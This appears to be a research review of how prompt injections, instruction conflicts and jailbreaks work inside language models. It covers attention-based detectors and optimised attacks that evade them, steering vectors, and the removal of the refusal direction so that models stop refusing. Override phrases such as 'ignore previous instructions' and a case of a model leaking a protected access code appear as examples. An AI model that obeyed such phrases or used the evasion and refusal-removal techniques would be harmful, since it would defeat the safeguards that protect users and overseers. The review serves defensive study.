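The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B with eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees and compared them on SEP, a benchmark that measures how well a model follows instructions while ignoring similar ones in its data. The score rose as the angle approached 90 degrees, peaked there at 71.4 percent, and fell at larger angles. This is useful evidence because the researchers changed the internal separation directly and the model's behaviour changed with it. However, SEP does not use an attacker who adapts to the model, so the score does not measure resistance to injection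 by a determined attacker.

Results from both methods suggest that a clearer internal role signal helps, as the role confusion theory predicts. They are weaker evidence about why ordinary models fail, because training also teaches the model what to do with the new signal. The model may learn not to act on anything marked as data, which would make fewer injections succeed even if role confusion had not caused the original weakness.

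Adding a role embedding also does not ensure that a model will use it, and Ye expects getting the model to do so to be the hard part. A commenter on *A Mechanistic Explanation of Prompt Injection* points out that the model could still rely on style alone, just as it can with tags. The commenter suggests training on examples where the embedding and the style conflict, then removing each signal in turn. If the model has learned to rely on the embedding, removing it should change compliance, while removing the style direction should not. Another commenter ran pilots of related designs and found only small gains over ordinary models.

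Even a model that always identified the source of a text correctly would still need some way to determine how much to trust it. The same commenter observed that models sometimes trust tools more than users, which is often sensible when the tool is a calculator or a search engine and the user is wrong about a fact. But text from a malicious web page also reaches the model as tool output. If source and trust are separate variables inside the model, correcting how it represents the source would stop only the attacks that depend on an error in that representation.

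## "Ignore previous instructions" and the shift of attention

Unlike fake role tags and forged reasoning, an order to ignore previous instructions often doesn't disguise who is speaking. It refers openly to the earlier instructions and tells the model to drop them, so role confusion is not the obvious explanation for why it works. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) proposes instead that the injected text draws attention away from the instruction the model should be following.

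### The distraction effect

In most of the models they tested, Hung and colleagues put a trusted instruction, such as an order to judge the sentiment of a sentence, in the system prompt and put the data, in this case the sentence, in the user's message. For each attention head, they then added up the attention from the last token of the prompt to the trusted instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, certain heads in Llama 3 8B gave the trusted instruction much less attention and shifted that attention to the injected one. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. Across models, it was clearest in heads in the first few layers and the middle layers.

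They also compared five kinds of injection. A naive injection just adds a new instruction to the data. Three others first add something to separate the new instruction from the original task: special characters such as a line break, an order to ignore previous instructions, or a fake answer that makes the task look finished. The fifth combines all three separators. The more often a kind of injection succeeded, the less total attention the trusted instruction received.

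That comparison uses only five averages, and the attacks differ in length and wording as well as in success. Results for individual attacks are better evidence. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* reports a larger shift in injections that succeeded than in ones that failed.

### From attention to a detector

Hung and colleagues turned the effect into a detector, called Attention Tracker, which uses a number they call the focus score. Their paper defines it as the attention that the instruction receives. The published code uses a ratio instead, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out:

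$$\text{focus score} = \frac{A(\text{instruction})}{A(\text{instruction}) + A(\text{data})}$$

Here $A$ is the total attention that one head gives from the last token to a stretch of text. The ratio leaves out attention to the rest of the prompt, including the first token, which often acts as an attention sink. If a head gives 0.60 of its attention to the first token, 0.32 to the instruction and 0.08 to the data, its focus score is 0.32/0.40, or 0.8. If an injection changes the instruction's share to 0.12 and the data's to 0.28, the score falls to 0.3.

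Most heads are not useful for detection, so the next step is to find the "important heads". Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired them with an instruction to say a certain word. To make the attack versions, they added an order to ignore that instruction and say something else. They kept a head only if its scores on the two sets were far apart compared with their spread:

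$$\mu_{\text{normal}} - 4\sigma_{\text{normal}} > \mu_{\text{attack}} + 4\sigma_{\text{attack}}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A head with means of 0.8 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both sets passes, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.08, the same head fails, because 0.48 is less than 0.62.

In Llama 3 8B, about 0.3 percent of heads passed, or roughly three out of 1,024. The detector averages the focus score over these heads and flags any input whose average falls below a threshold. On a public set of injections from the company deepset, it reached an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 when it used every head. A stricter rule that kept only 0.1 percent of heads lowered the AUROC to 0.869.

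The results were similar in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark and between 0.97 and 0.99 on the deepset data. Two existing detectors trained on large collections of injections were less consistent. One scored 0.69 and 0.90 on the two sets, and the other 0.97 and 0.75.

These scores do not show that one threshold would work on every task, because Hung and colleagues averaged the results over combinations of tasks. Suppose normal inputs score 0.9 and attacks 0.7 on one task, while normal inputs score 0.6 and attacks 0.4 on another. The AUROC is perfect on each task, but a threshold that catches the attacks on the first would also flag the normal inputs on the second. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that Attention Tracker had a high AUROC but significant rates of false alarms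 or missed attacks.

The deepset test also raises doubts about what the heads respond to. The data came without a trusted instruction, so Hung and colleagues supplied a filler that told the model to say a meaningless string. They tried other fillers on the small Qwen2 model, and AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98. The filler "today is tuesday" gives the model nothing to do but still gave 0.965, so in that case the shift can't mean that the model abandoned one task for another. These heads are probably drawn to something in the injected text, and so attend less to whatever came before it.

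### Long tool outputs

Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on agents, using the same five models. They treated the user's request as the instruction and the tool's output as the data, and measured attention at the step where the agent processes the output containing the injection. They also fixed an error in the original code that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models.

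The detector still did well on the deepset data when its heads were chosen using the original synthetic sentences. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.39 for Qwen, 0.50 for Phi, 0.53 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral. Only Gemma's, at 0.83, was well above chance.

AgentDojo's inputs are much longer than deepset's because the tools return structured records. In Llama, the focus scores of normal and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, whereas on deepset the normal inputs scored clearly higher. A long output may already take so much attention that one more sentence barely changes the focus score. If the request gets 0.05 of a head's attention and the output 0.45, the score is 0.10. Moving another 0.01 from the request to an injected command lowers it only to 0.08, and ordinary differences between tasks could easily hide that drop. An agent also has to read tool output closely to do tasks such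 as finding the amount of a bill and paying it.

Kawasaki and Lee blame both the length and the structure of the outputs, but they did not vary the two separately. Hung and colleagues found that adding more data lowered the focus score only slightly, so length may not be the main cause.

Attention Tracker also gives every important head the same weight and discards the rest. Kawasaki and Lee built an alternative, AttnDA, that uses all heads. Each head's weight is the difference between its mean focus scores on attacked and normal inputs, divided by a measure of how much those scores vary. A head whose focus on the instruction rises under attack can therefore count as evidence too. The table gives AUROC averaged over the five models:

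| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training data | AttnDA, synthetic training data | Attention Tracker, matching training data | AttnDA, matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention on AgentDojo evidently contains a usable signal, since AttnDA reached 0.94 when trained on other AgentDojo examples. But when Kawasaki and Lee trained it on one of the other three datasets, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo.

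The reason may be that attention heads respond differently to attacks in different datasets. In Qwen2 1.5B, nearly all heads paid less attention to the instruction during attacks on deepset and LLMail-Inject, as the distraction effect predicts. On AgentDojo, 42 percent of heads paid more attention to it, and Attention Tracker's selection rule excludes all of these heads. The weights that AttnDA learned on AgentDojo also had almost nothing in common with those it learned on any other dataset.

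Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 AgentDojo samples to divide between training and testing. A quarter of the heads did not keep a stable direction when the researchers resampled the training data, so the 42 percent is a rough figure. They have stronger support for the broader result that a few heads that lose focus when an injection is short are not a universal sign of attack.

### Why attention weights do not establish cause

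An attention weight is only part of what one token contributes to another. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, write the contribution of token $i$ to token $j$ through one head, leaving out some rescaling, as

$$Y_{i \to j} = A_{j,i}\, X_i\, W$$

where $A_{j,i}$ is the attention weight, $X_i$ is the earlier token's vector and $W$ is a matrix that determines what the head copies. If the instruction has a weight of 0.5 but $X_iW$ has a length of 0.1, its contribution has a length of 0.05. An injected token with a weight of only 0.1 contributes eight times as much if its copied vector has a length of 4. The direction of that vector matters as well, because later layers may ignore it.

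Even a large contribution may not be the reason a model obeys. A model that has already begun to treat an injected command as its task will attend to the command to work out what to write, so the shift in attention may result from the decision to obey. Attention may also shift when a model refuses, since it has to read an injection to recognise it.

Injections can succeed without lowering the focus score in the important heads. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* optimised injections to evade Attention Tracker while still producing the attacker's chosen response, and every injection that evaded it also produced that response. Attention may still have shifted in heads that the detector does not track.

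Activation patching also provides evidence against the idea that a few early heads determine the outcome. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* tested Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, with attacks that included direct orders to ignore all previous instructions. Replacing the last token's activation with an average from runs where the model resisted the attack had little effect at any layer up to and including 18. Whatever the earlier heads had copied to that token did not determine the outcome, because later layers could still attend to the injection.

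At layer 24, the same replacement made the model resist in 90.5 percent of cases. Replacing only that layer's attention output, or only its MLP output, did so in 21.4 percent. Most of the influence had therefore reached the last token before layer 24. It probably built up over several layers, which makes it hard to attribute to any one set of attention weights.

The size of this effect depends on the attacks. It was 66 percent on a set of "ignore instructions" attacks from the game Gandalf, compared with 32 percent for random vectors of the same size. It was about 12 percent on two more varied collections. But Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AgentDojo's Slack tasks. At layer 20, they copied activations from runs where the attack had succeeded into runs where it had failed. Attack success rose to 65.4 percent when they copied the activation at the final position, but to only 7.5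 percent at another position.

### Blocking and redirecting attention

A better test is to change the attention itself. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 28 successful injections against Qwen3.5-27B and blocked the model's attention to the injected text. Blocking it in layers 31 to 47 reversed nine of the injections (32 percent), compared with four (14 percent) in earlier layers and three (11 percent) in later ones. This evidence is causal but thin. With so few cases, the difference between layers could be due to chance, and most of the injections still succeeded despite the blocking, presumably because other layers could still carry the information.

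*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence. The software around the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. Each attention head multiplies its attention to each kind of token by a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If a head divides its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command, a gate of 0.1 on untrusted text changes the split from 50–50 to about 91–9.

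Shilov and colleagues trained only these gates, 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then tested the model against injections written by another model they had trained for that purpose. The highest success rate was 97 percent against the ordinary model and 10 percent against the gated one. In Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 99 to 1 percent. Changing how attention is distributed is therefore enough to stop many injections. But an attack with full access to the gated gpt-oss-20b still reached 50 percent success, with about three times as much computation.

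The choice of heads matters. When Shilov and colleagues reduced attention to untrusted text equally in every head of gpt-oss-20b, they had to give up either safety or usefulness. On AgentDojo, when they cut the untrusted text's weight relative to other text to about a quarter, 11.1 percent of attacks succeeded and the model completed 60.8 percent of the user's tasks. Cutting the weight to about a tenth lowered attack success to 1.5 percent but task completion to 50.8 percent. With the learned gates, 1.1 percent of attacks succeeded and the model completed 59.6 percent of tasks.

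Some of the gates even directed relatively more attention to untrusted text. Shilov and colleagues suspected that these heads help the model notice injections. They tested this on emails from LLMail-Inject, asking gpt-oss-20b to summarise each email and flag any injected instruction:

| Gates in use | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that reduce attention to untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
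| Only those that increase it | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, the model flagged more than twice as many injections as the ordinary model and did not obey more of them. The obedience rates are too low to conclude much from their differences, but attending to an injected command can clearly help a model detect it as well as obey it. This may also help explain why some heads in Kawasaki and Lee's experiment shifted in an unexpected direction.

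Gating also changed the role scores that Ye and colleagues introduced. In gpt-oss-20b, it lowered the Userness of injected commands, and a probe recognised tool output as tool text much more accurately. This could mean attention affects which role the model assigns to a passage. But the gates depend on where the text came from, so a probe trained on the gated model may only be detecting the gates' effect.

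### Machine-optimised suffixes

Attention also carries the effect of the jailbreak suffixes that Greedy Coordinate Gradient produces. Ben-Tov and colleagues studied 1,200 of these in Gemma 2 2B. When they prevented the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, the jailbreaks almost always failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix stopped the jailbreaks only occasionally.

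In the reverse experiment, they replaced the attention outputs at those template tokens in failed jailbreaks with outputs from successful jailbreaks for the same request. Most of the failed attempts then succeeded, which is stronger causal evidence than stopping a jailbreak.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last token, rather than relying on attention weights. The optimised suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including a handcrafted one that demanded an agreeable opening. The harmful request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more, with a correlation of 0.55 in layer 20.

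The comparison with injections is limited because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model still answers the harmful request, so the suffix cannot remove the request's influence altogether. It seems to weaken that influence when a refusal would begin, while later tokens in the reply can still attend to the request.

Optimised text can also work as an injection, and its attention patterns then look more like those of human-written injections. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a later attention-based detector that had not been exposed to optimised attacks. On Llama 2, it still detected attacks generated by Greedy Coordinate Gradient with 92.5 to 100 percent accuracy.

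### One attack family or a common step

The distraction effect is probably part of following any instruction and not specific to the words "ignore previous instructions". Only attention moves information between tokens, so a model can't carry out a command in its prompt unless later tokens attend to it, directly or through other tokens. Every successful injection must therefore draw some attention to the injected text.

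Hung and colleagues' results support this. They chose their attention heads using only orders to ignore an instruction, yet the detector also worked on other attacks. One of the four kinds in their Open-Prompt-Injection test was the naive attack, which does not mention the earlier instruction. If the detector had caught the other three perfectly but done no better than chance on naive attacks, its AUROC would have been about 0.88, not 0.99 or 1.00. The same step matters for legitimate instructions. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work that made models follow instructions better by increasing attention to them.

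The comparison of five attacks suggests that an order to ignore earlier instructions may still make the shift larger. To test this, researchers would need to replace the order with a neutral sentence of the same length and keep the injected command unchanged. They would also need to compare injections with prompts in which the user legitimately changes the task halfway through. If attention shifts just as much in those prompts, the shift shows which instruction the model is following but not why it followed an untrusted one.

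## Conflicts between system and user instructions

In another common attack, the user tells the model that its instructions have changed. The user might write that the developer has updated the system prompt, and then supply new rules. If the model follows them, it lets user text override system text, which the instruction hierarchy forbids. Explaining why this works requires knowing how a model represents instructions and what determines which one it follows when two conflict.

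### Instructions without a conflict

The first studies looked at single instructions, with no conflicting ones. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would obey an instruction. The probes' AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks with familiar kinds of instruction, but near chance on new kinds of instruction, so they had not found a general signal of obedience. Steering the model along the probes' direction improved compliance only slightly more than steering it along random directions. The direction was also more closely related to the prompt's phrasing than to the task's difficulty.

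Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate vector for each instruction. They took requests such as one for facts about Lionel Messi, with and without an added instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. They averaged the difference in activations at the last token and scaled it to length 1, giving a direction $u$. To steer a new prompt with activation $x$, they added $c$ units of $u$, where

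$$c = \bar{z} - x \cdot u$$

and $\bar{z}$ is the average score along $u$ of prompts that contain the instruction. If those prompts average 8 and the new one scores 3, they add 5 units.

Steering raised compliance with format instructions from about 10 to about 30 percent across four models when the instruction was not written out. When it was written out, compliance was already 60 to 90 percent, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models. The JSON vector also made tokens such as "JSON" and opening brackets more likely, so it evidently represents what the instruction asks for. The method does not capture who gave the instruction.

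Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that models have no universal mechanism for following instructions. They trained probes on nine tasks in three models. Removing the information used by a probe trained on all nine tasks barely affected most single-task probes. They also found almost no sign, before a reply began, of whether it would follow the instruction, which seems to contradict Heo and colleagues. But at least some of the replies came from existing datasets, not from the model being tested. The model's activations before such a reply could not show whether it would follow the instruction, so this result is weak evidence about what models compute in advance.

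### Eight models and 41 conflicts

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain English. A program checked which instruction each reply followed. The researchers tested every pair twice, swapping the system and user instructions, so that a model that tends towards plain English would not appear to favour either role. They combined five wordings of the system instruction with five of the user's. One user wording claimed that the system instructions had been updated, and another told the model to ignore everything before it.

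All eight models followed each instruction at least 94 percent of the time when no other instruction conflicted with it. When the system and user instructions conflicted, the models followed the system instruction between 10 and 96 percent of the time.

A model could follow the system instruction merely because it comes first. As a control, the researchers put both instructions in one user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They subtracted that rate from the rate at which it followed the system instruction when the conflicting instructions were in separate system and user messages. If a model follows the first instruction 40 percent of the time in the control and the system instruction 60 percent of the time in separate messages, the difference is +0.20.

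| Model | Difference | Apparent effect of the system role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Adds authority |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Adds authority |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Adds authority |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | None |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Reduces authority |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Reduces authority |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Reduces authority |

Gemma-3-27B gave the system text no extra weight, although 34 percent of its replies mentioned the conflict. A simple explanation is that its chat template has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn.

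The order to ignore previous instructions cut system compliance to 2 percent or less on both Llama models. Compliance did not fall comparably on the three models in which the system role added authority. Llama-3.1-8B, though, followed the system in only 10 percent of conflicts across all the wordings, so the order could lower its compliance only slightly, and an attacker could usually succeed with a plain request. Strengthening the system prompt did not help that model, whereas a claim that the system configuration was locked and had absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points.

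The control has a weakness, because moving both instructions into one message removes the boundary between messages as well as the difference in role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) shows that this boundary has a large effect. The study collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, keeping the text of each instruction fixed and varying only how it reached the model. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first 72 to 95 percent of the time. That rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when the instructions were in separate messages. A negative difference in the table could therefore come partly from the boundary rather than the system role.

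Laddha and colleagues also tested the effect of the role more cleanly. They put the same labelled policy first in the conversation, either as a real system message or as a separate user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy less often when it was a system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points, with reasoning on or off. They did not test Llama, but their result makes it more believable that a system role can reduce an instruction's authority. The effect also depends on the task, since gpt-oss-20b was among the models where the system role helped in the other experiment.

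### Reading which instruction will win

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two outcomes) of 0.97. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 0.50.

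Much of the outcome can be predicted without looking inside the model, because the model follows the user far more often on some pairs than on others. A classifier given only the pair, its arrangement and the two wordings reached 0.80. Adding the activations seems to improve this by 17 percentage points.

That may be an overestimate. The surface classifier has one weight for each pair and a single weight for the arrangement, shared by all 41 pairs. Suppose a model always chooses plain English over JSON, whoever asks for it. It then follows the system in one arrangement and the user in the other, a pattern this classifier cannot represent. A classifier with a weight for each combination of pair and arrangement might score well above 0.80.

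The score also depends on the type of probe. The difference of means scored 0.81, hardly better than the surface features, and logistic regression scored 0.92. The probe that scored 0.97 also accounts for how much the activations vary.

The best probes for two other models were nearly as accurate, at 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b. But the Qwen probe read the last token of the reply and the gpt-oss probe read the first, so at least the Qwen probe may only have detected what the model had already written. Probes trained on one category of conflict also transferred poorly to others. In Qwen2.5-7B, they averaged 0.68 on their own category and 0.50 on the rest, so they did not identify a general signal for "the system wins", though the model may still have one.

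### Changing which instruction wins

Predicting the outcome of a conflict does not show what determines it, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and two opening greetings. They counted only coherent replies. One steering setting appeared to double compliance with the system instruction, but 98 percent of its replies were repetition loops.

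Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2 percent of coherent replies. The researchers trained a logistic-regression probe at layer 12 for each of four conflicts and averaged the probes' directions. Steering with this average raised that share to 53.0 percent at the best strength. At a lower strength, the average gave 39.5 percent, while each direction alone gave 11 to 26 percent. Averaging probably cancels much of what is specific to each conflict and keeps what they share.

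It is less clear that the shared part represents the system's authority. For lists and greetings, compliance was high in both arrangements, which a push towards one format could not explain. For JSON and tense, compliance stayed near zero in one arrangement. The steered model followed a system prompt that asked for plain English but not one that asked for JSON, so in that conflict the vector may only push the model towards plain English. Some apparent successes on tense were also false, because the checking program counted future-tense replies as present tense.

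The direction that best separated the outcomes on these four conflicts hardly steered the model. It raised compliance to only 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition, probably because the method calculates a direction by dividing the difference between the two averages by the variance of the activations.

Suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently. Between the two outcomes, the first number differs by 4 on average and the second by 1. The first has a standard deviation of 4, and the second a standard deviation of only 0.2. Dividing by the variances gives

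$$\left(\frac{4}{4^2},\; \frac{1}{0.2^2}\right) = (0.25,\; 25)$$

so the direction points almost entirely along the second number. This is ideal for prediction, because the outcomes are five standard deviations apart on the second number and only one apart on the first. But a push of 4 units along this direction moves the second number by 20 standard deviations, far outside its normal range, and barely changes the first. If later layers act on the first number, the push disrupts the model without changing its choice.

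A single logistic-regression probe trained on all four conflicts also steered less well than the average. The conflicts with the largest activation differences dominated the probe, so steering with it had little effect on the other conflicts.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, had already tried to steer the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, using social cues. The model often ignores the system prompt but usually follows an instruction that most professionals supposedly endorse. Zeng averaged the model's activations over conflicts between a majority and a minority, then subtracted its average activations over conflicts between system and user. Zeng added the result to the model's activations to try to give the system prompt the majority's influence.

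The vector pushed the output in the same direction whichever role gave the instruction. In one test, the system prompt required the word "like" at least ten times and the user prompt required it fewer than two times. The steered reply used it 20 times. When the two instructions were swapped, the steered reply used it 339 times, although the system prompt now required fewer than two. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of role.

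These are only a few examples, and the vector may have degraded the output. The reply with 339 uses was one phrase repeated. In another test, where the system asked for a short answer and the user for a long one, a random vector of the same length also shortened the reply at high strengths. Zeng's probes may explain why the vector did not work as intended. The direction that predicted the winner in system–user conflicts was almost perpendicular to the directions for social cues, so a vector built from social cues would probably have little effect on the system's authority.

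### Directions but no circuit

In this work, researchers have found directions that predict which instruction a model follows, and one that can often change the outcome in one model. They have not found a circuit, meaning a set of attention heads and neurons traced from the two instructions to the decision.

Research on a related conflict suggests what evidence would be needed to identify a circuit that resolves conflicts between system and user instructions. When a prompt states a fact that contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to use either the prompt or what it learned. Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, traced this choice to a handful of attention heads in late layers in three model families, using five methods that included ablating the heads and patching the paths between components. The base and instruction-trained versions of each model shared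 60 to 82 percent of their circuit components, so instruction training had mostly changed the strength of existing components.

Researchers have found candidate parts of a circuit for following instructions. *Weight Patching* (2026) identifies attention heads that attend much more to instruction text than the matching heads in the base model do, and neurons whose removal can make instruction-following collapse abruptly. These components support instruction-following in general and don't necessarily decide between two sources of instructions. *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) studies conflicts, ranking heads by how much their attention changes between compatible and conflicting instructions. But a head's attention can change without influencing the decision, and this also applies to the heads that attend less to the trusted instruction during an injection.

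### Shortcuts in place of roles

A model that never learned to tell the system role from the user role may have no circuit for doing so. Developers try to teach the distinction by training models on examples of the instruction hierarchy. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They instructed GPT-3.5 in the system prompt to refuse certain requests, such as ones for specific investment advice. They then added an order to ignore the constraints and give the user whatever they ask for, placing it either in the user's message or at the end of the system prompt. In the system prompt, the order is a legitimate change to the rules, so the model should usually stop refusing.

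The ordinary model refused the override order 100 percent of the time when it came from the user and 74 percent of the time when it came from the system. After training on the hierarchy, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 percent of the time, respectively. The trained model refused more often overall but was less sensitive to whether the user or the system gave the order. Researchers who tested override orders only in user messages would have concluded that the training succeeded.

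Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B using only harmless examples, so that it could not memorise attacks. In each example, the user's text could be read as either data or an instruction. In one, the system prompt tells the model to classify whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question rather than answer it.

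Training greatly improved the model's resistance to some attacks, but the model had learned to treat certain types of task as instructions wherever they appeared, rather than to distinguish the system and user roles. When the researchers swapped the system and user text, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data discouraged this shortcut, and resistance to hijacking attacks from Tensor Trust rose from 33 to 72 percent.

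The improved model relied on how close text was to the start of the prompt. On one test attack, it was right every time when the key instruction came first, but less than 50 percent of the time when a few general sentences, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, preceded that instruction. To check whether the meaning of those sentences mattered, Wang and colleagues inserted empty tokens instead. In another test, they left the text unchanged and raised only the numbers that mark each token's position. In both tests, the model became less likely to follow the system's instruction as the distance grew.

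The researchers' fix adds a fixed gap between the position numbers of the system and user text, during training and afterwards. If the last system token is at position 8 and the gap is 512, the first user token moves from position 9 to 521. On the original training data, the gap raised Llama's resistance to system prompt extraction from 33 to 62 percent, but its resistance to hijacking only from 33 to 37 percent. Training the vectors of the role markers made almost no difference to either. This fits the researchers' suspicion that markers at the boundaries are too weak a signal for the tokens between them.

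### Position and system text

Position has a similar effect inside gpt-oss-20b, where it influences the role probes' Systemness score more than the system tags do. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. Ordinary chat at the very beginning had a Systemness of nearly 100 percent, while the real system prompt had about 5 percent. The probes could not have learned to link position with Systemness from their training data, which controlled for position.

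Systemness also helps somewhat in predicting how conflicts are resolved. On 160 prompts with opposing system and user instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted with an AUROC of 0.74 whether the model would follow the user's instruction. This is a moderate improvement over prompt length, which gave 0.59. Nobody has changed Systemness directly to see whether the model then follows the other instruction.

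Not every model gives priority to earlier text. Laddha and colleagues found that when a policy sent first in the system message conflicted with later lines, gpt-oss followed the policy in most cases, but every Qwen model they tested did so less than half the time. Models in the Qwen 3 family usually followed the later of two conflicting messages. An attacker who tells those models that the instructions have changed therefore benefits from sending the later message, whether or not the model accepts the claim as true.

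### Where the process fails

In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) describe three stages at which a model can fail when instructions conflict: identifying the relevant instructions, resolving the conflict between them and writing a reply that respects the result. They located failures by reading the reasoning that models wrote before answering. If the reasoning left out the system's instruction, they counted an identification failure. If it mentioned both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one, they counted a resolution failure. Sometimes the reasoning was correct but the reply still broke the rule, which is a failure at the third stage.

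The researchers placed up to eight harmless exchanges between the conflicting instructions. When the instructions conflicted about the form of the reply and were next to each other, most of Qwen3.6-35B's failures were in resolving the conflict. With more text between them, it increasingly failed to identify the system's instruction. Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards identification failures, but it failed less often overall. When the system was protecting a secret, most of Qwen3.6-35B's failures were in resolving the conflict, while most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were in the final reply. In one example of a final-reply failure, a user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal an access code, then included the access code in the pseudocode.

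A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside it, since an instruction missing from the reasoning may still be present in the activations. One of Kariyappa and Suh's own experiments suggests this. A system instruction told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. As the number of exchanges between the two instructions rose from one to eight, compliance with the system instruction fell from 61.7 percent to zero. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether the instructions conflicted, it was almost always right, regardless of the number of exchanges. The English-only instruction stayed at the start of the prompt throughout, so a change in its position cannot explain the decline. The model could still retrieve the instruction but did not use it unless prompted to check.

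Kariyappa and Suh tested two checks that help models follow higher-ranking instructions. In one, the model reviewed its draft against those instructions and rewrote it if necessary. In the other, it looked for conflicts in the input while it was answering. The better check reduced violations on conflicts about form by 81 to 99 percent in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The reduction on GPT-5.3 was 45 percent against attackers who adapted to the checks.

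## Jailbreak prompts and the refusal direction

A jailbreak, unlike an injection, has to get past dispositions that training has stored in the model's weights. The best-studied candidate for how those dispositions produce a refusal is the refusal direction, a direction in activation space. Removing it makes a model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse.

### Finding the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. At every layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones to get a candidate for the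 refusal direction $r$.

The researchers tested each candidate direction on 32 more requests of each kind and kept the one that worked best. Removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

To remove the direction from an activation $x$, they subtracted the part of $x$ that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}$$

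where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8), for example, a harmful request at (4, 7) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 along this direction. Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which scores zero but keeps everything that was at right angles to the direction.

When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the health benefits of yoga, saying they could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

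The researchers got the same effect permanently by editing the weights so that no component could write along the direction. The direction controls refusal fairly specifically, since in the largest model of each family this edit changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

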